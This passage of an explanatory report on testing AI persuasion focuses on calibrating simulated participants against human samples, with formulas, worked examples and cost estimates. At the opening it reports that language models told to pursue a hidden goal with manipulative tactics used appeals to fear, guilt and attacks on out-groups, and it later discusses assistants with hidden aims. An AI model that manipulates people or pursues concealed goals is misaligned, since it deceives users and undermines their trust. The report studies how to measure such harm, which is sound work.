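| Pursue a hidden goal with manipulative tactics | 30.3% | 64.5% |
| Pursue a hidden goal without deception | 8.8% | 22.3% |

Instructions to manipulate greatly increased the use of these cues with both simulated and human participants. The three most common cues were also the same in both settings: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and attacks on an outside group. But the rates were more than twice as high with simulated participants, so the simulated rates would be a poor estimate of how often real users would encounter manipulation.

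Akbulut and colleagues think the gap probably comes from differences in how real and simulated participants behave. The four simulated personas combined high or low expertise with high or low resistance, and all were prompted to take an interest in the arguments and ask follow-up questions. A real participant can finish the conversation by replying "ok" five times. A persuader facing a persistent opponent has more reason to try other tactics, which may include appeals to fear or guilt.

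A higher rate of manipulative cues doesn't necessarily mean more persuasion. In the real conversations, participants were less likely to move towards the model's position when it had appealed to fear or guilt. A developer who used the synthetic conversations to estimate harm could therefore overstate how often the model manipulates people and misjudge which tactics work. To measure how much of the gap comes from the simulated participants' unusual willingness to argue, researchers could tell them to write as briefly as the real ones did and then count the cues again.

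## Correcting simulated results with a human sample

A researcher can correct for simulated savers' overreaction if she knows its size, but to measure it she has to give some real savers the same task. She gains less from the simulation as the number of real savers she needs increases.

### Replacing people, choosing what to test, or correcting the answer

Hullman and colleagues distinguish three ways to use simulated answers. Researchers can treat them as interchangeable with human answers, use them only to decide what to test on people, or use statistical calibration, which combines them with a human sample and corrects for the difference.

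Researchers who replace people with a simulation usually check it first. They show that simulated savers respond like real ones to a few chatbots, then test the next chatbot on simulated savers alone. For this to be valid, the model must not have seen the scenarios in training, and its errors must not change the averages used to calculate the effect. Confirming the second condition requires the human data that the simulation was meant to replace. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration by Egami and colleagues (2024) in which an estimate based on a model's labels was off by about 30%, even though the labels were 90% accurate.

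Detailed information about each person doesn't prevent large errors either. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed two experiments on whether opt-in or opt-out wording changed people's choices. GPT-5.4 received a profile of each of the 600 participants, based on 500 earlier survey questions, and predicted their choice under each wording. In the participants' actual responses, the wording changed choices by about 4 percentage points for organ donation and 25 for green energy. When the researchers used the model's predictions to fill in what each person would have chosen under the other wording, the estimates became −28 and −20 points.

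Using a simulation only to choose what to test is less risky, because people still supply the final result. A developer with 20 versions of a chatbot could simulate all of them and test the four highest scorers on real savers. In a safety test, the main danger is that a version that would mislead real savers scores low with simulated ones and is never tested on people. Testing a few randomly chosen low scorers as well would give some warning of this. Hullman and colleagues describe a project in which a simulation got the direction of 10 out of 12 effects right, and both failures were among the smaller effects. Differences between versions of one chatbot are likely to be small too.

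### The corrected estimate

Calibration needs a large set of simulated answers and a smaller set of human answers, each paired with the model's prediction of that person's answer.

corrected average = simulated average on the large set + (human average − simulated average on the shared set)

To estimate a treatment effect, the researcher corrects the average outcome in the conversation group and in the comparison group, then subtracts the second from the first. The outcome might be, for example, the share of savers who move money into the risky fund.

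| | Conversation group | Comparison group | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, large set | 45% | 30% | 15 pp |
| Human, shared set | 28% | 20% | 8 pp |
| Simulated, shared set | 42% | 28% | 14 pp |
| Corrected | 31% | 22% | 9 pp |

The corrected shares are 45 + (28 − 42) = 31% and 30 + (20 − 28) = 22%. Working directly with the effects gives the same answer:

corrected effect = 15 + (8 − 14) = 9 pp

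The corrected effect of 9 is much closer to the human effect than to the simulated one because the sum can be rewritten as 8 + (15 − 14). The simulation contributes only the 1-point difference between its effects on the two sets, which suggests that the people in the shared set happened to be slightly harder to persuade than average. If the simulation had exaggerated both of its effects by another 20 points, the corrected effect would still be 9.

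If the simulation predicts people poorly, that 1-point difference is mostly noise, and the researcher should count only part of it:

corrected effect = human effect + λ × (simulated effect on the large set − simulated effect on the shared set)

Setting λ to 1 gives the basic correction, and setting it to 0 ignores the simulation. A λ of 0.5 would give 8.5 pp here. The tuned form of prediction-powered inference, a widely used calibration method, chooses the λ that makes the estimate most precise. The researcher can also choose a different λ for each group, in case the model predicts one group better than the other.

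### How many participants a simulation saves

In each group, the variance of the basic corrected average has two parts:

variance = (variance of simulated answers ÷ N) + (variance of human answer minus simulated answer ÷ n)

N is the number of simulated answers in the large set and n is the number of people in the shared set. Simulated answers are cheap, so N can be large enough to make the first part negligible. The second part is small only if the simulation predicts individual people's answers well or if n is large, which means paying for more people.

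With the best λ, the variance becomes:

variance = (variance of human answers ÷ n) × (1 − ρ² × N ÷ (N + n))

Here ρ is the correlation between people's real and simulated answers within a group. The table assumes 500 people and 10,000 simulated answers in each group, with the same variance in real and simulated answers. It gives the number of people per group needed for the same precision without simulation.

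| Correlation (ρ) | Basic correction (λ = 1) | Best λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1,111 | 1,280 |
| 0.50 | 476 | 656 |
| 0.37 | 382 | 575 |
| 0.13 | 279 | 508 |

When simulated and human answers correlate at 0.80, the simulation more than doubles the effective size of the human sample. At 0.13, it adds the equivalent of eight people at best, and the basic correction has the same effect as discarding almost half the sample. Adding more simulated answers barely helps. At a correlation of 0.37, using a million per group would raise the effective sample size only from 575 to 579.

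If each participant costs $5 and each simulated answer costs one cent, the 10,500 simulated answers cost $105. At a correlation of 0.37, they are equivalent to 75 more participants per group, who would cost $375. At 0.13, the simulation costs more than the $40 it saves.

Hewitt and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between simulated and real effects, but that figure doesn't belong in this table. It compares average effects across treatments, whereas ρ measures how well a model predicts which people give high or low answers.

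### Gains in real experiments

The two lowest correlations in the table come from Arbour and colleagues' experiments. With a tuned correction, GPT-5.4's predictions reduced the variance by 13.7% for green energy (ρ about 0.37) and 2.1% for organ donation (ρ about 0.13). The basic correction increased the variance by 8% for green energy and 36% for organ donation.

Other applications show gains of a similar size. According to Hullman and colleagues, Broska and colleagues (2025) combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones. The combined estimate was as precise as one from at most 11,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13%. Krsteski and colleagues (2025) gained up to 14% on two large social surveys, using 100 human responses. De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Randomized Experiments Using Foundation Models*, combined predictions from several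 models and matched the usual precision with up to 20% fewer participants. They had cut each study to 75 people, so this means at most about 15 fewer people.

One of De Bartolomeis and colleagues' examples, which is close to persuasion, measured whether presenting cancel culture as a free speech issue made Americans more opposed to it. But participants read a fixed text, and no published study of AI persuasion appears to have used calibration yet. Van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package*, illustrate their calibration software with invented data on a persuasive message. In their example, a $5,000 budget pays for either 1,000 human participants or 970 human participants and 7,500 simulated ones, and the mixed sample is as precise as about 1,900 human participants. However, they generated the simulated answers from the human ones,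 so the two sets of answers had correlations of about 0.77 and 0.64 in the two groups, well above any in Arbour and colleagues' experiments.

Persuasion tests may gain even less from simulation, because most already ask for a rating before the conversation. In an experiment on a large online platform, Arbour and colleagues found that adjusting for users' earlier behaviour reduced the variance by 15.5%. Adjusting for a language model's predictions reduced it by 1.3%, and using both reduced it by 16.4%. If first and final ratings correlate at 0.8, adjusting for the first rating removes 64% of the variance without any simulation. Simulation can then help only by predicting which people with the same first rating will move more. If those predictions correlated at 0.2 with the real differences, they would remove 4% of the remaining variance. Calibration is more promising for outcomes with no earlier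 measurement, such as signing a petition.

### Correcting towards the people in the sample

Calibration assumes that the people in the shared set and the profiles in the large set come from the same population, and that the researcher assigns the conversation at random in both. It also assumes that the same model and prompt produce all the simulated answers, without using the human answers from the shared set. Under these assumptions, the corrected effect is right on average in large samples, though any single estimate can still be wrong.

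A study can meet all of these assumptions without including anyone from the target audience. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) describes it as standard practice to draw simulated profiles from the same population as the human experiment. If that experiment recruited crowdworkers, the corrected estimate of 9 pp is for crowdworkers. If real savers would move by only 3 pp, adding simulated answers would narrow the margin of error around 9 pp and make the wrong answer look more certain. For the estimate to apply to savers, the shared human sample has to come from savers.

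The problem remains even if the simulated people in the large set have savers' profiles. Suppose the simulation then shows an effect of 12 percentage points. Subtracting the 6-point exaggeration measured among crowdworkers gives 6 points, but if savers really move by 3 points, the simulation exaggerated their response by 9. The correction works for savers only if the simulation is wrong by the same amount for both audiences.

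A correction learned from healthy crowdworkers could be far too small or too large for a grieving widow or a retired fund manager. Hullman and colleagues cite evidence that models can be less accurate at predicting the answers of older people and historically disadvantaged groups. They also describe a study in which a model answering as members of an identity group came closer to what outsiders expected of that group than to what its members said.

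Guerdan and colleagues (2025) developed a method for human samples that don't match the target. It reweights the sample and models people's answers, and it remains valid if either the weights or the model is correct. Like reweighting between groups of crowdworkers, it can't supply information about people missing from the sample.

The alternative is to recruit a small sample from the target audience. Suppose a researcher recruits 40 retired fund managers per group, and their ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points. The margin of error on the treatment effect is then about ±11 points. Calibration with a correlation of 0.37 would reduce it to about ±10, equivalent to recruiting six more managers per group. That is worthwhile if each manager charges $200, but the estimate is still much less precise than a large study's. With so few people, the estimate of the best λ is also unreliable.

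### Conversations that take different paths

A real saver and her simulated counterpart read the same words in a leaflet. In a conversation, each reply shapes the other side's next message, as in the simulated tutoring sessions in *SimulatorArena* (2025), a benchmark of simulated users. If the real saver mentions her brother and the simulated one asks about fees, the chatbot will make different arguments to each. After five turns, their final ratings may be only weakly related.

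Calibration can still be valid if the researcher treats the whole simulated conversation as a single prediction. She gives the model a person's profile and first rating, runs the conversation, records the final rating, and does the same for everyone in both sets. The different paths then reduce the correlation, so calibration saves fewer participants, but they don't bias the result.

Showing the model each real transcript and asking it to predict the saver's final rating can bias the corrected result. These predictions would probably be more accurate, but the large set has no real transcripts, so predictions there would have to come from simulated conversations. Suppose people in the conversation group give an average rating of 55, and the model predicts 58 from their transcripts. In the large set, simulated savers ask more questions and draw out more arguments, so the model predicts 66.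 The corrected average would be 66 + (55 − 58) = 63, which is 8 points too high.

The correction also applies only to the persuader it was measured on. Simulated savers might exaggerate a fact-listing chatbot's effect by 6 points and a storytelling chatbot's effect by only 1. Subtracting 6 points from both would understate the storytelling chatbot's effect by 5 points and could reverse the chatbots' ranking. A developer therefore needs some human conversations with each new model, even if the simulated persuadee stays the same.

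Training a simulated user on real conversations doesn't avoid this. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) explains that changing the assistant produces conversations unlike the training data, and that errors build up over successive turns. The paper suggests starting from the opening of a real conversation and simulating only a few turns, or periodically collecting new human conversations. In a persuasion test, the opening should stop at the saver's first message, because anything longer would include the old chatbot's arguments.

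*Controllable User Simulation* (2026) tries another remedy, training the simulated user with the assistant's instructions as an extra input. This could be a problem when the assistant has a hidden aim. Real people changed their views only half as much when Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed them the chatbot's instructions, and a simulated saver given the assistant's instructions might also become harder to persuade.

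A researcher can catch some of these mistakes by comparing the simulated averages in the two sets, group by group. If both sets come from the same population and procedure, the averages should differ only by chance. In the transcript example, the gap between 58 and 66 would have revealed the problem before anyone reported the 63. This check won't catch the error if both sets describe the wrong audience.
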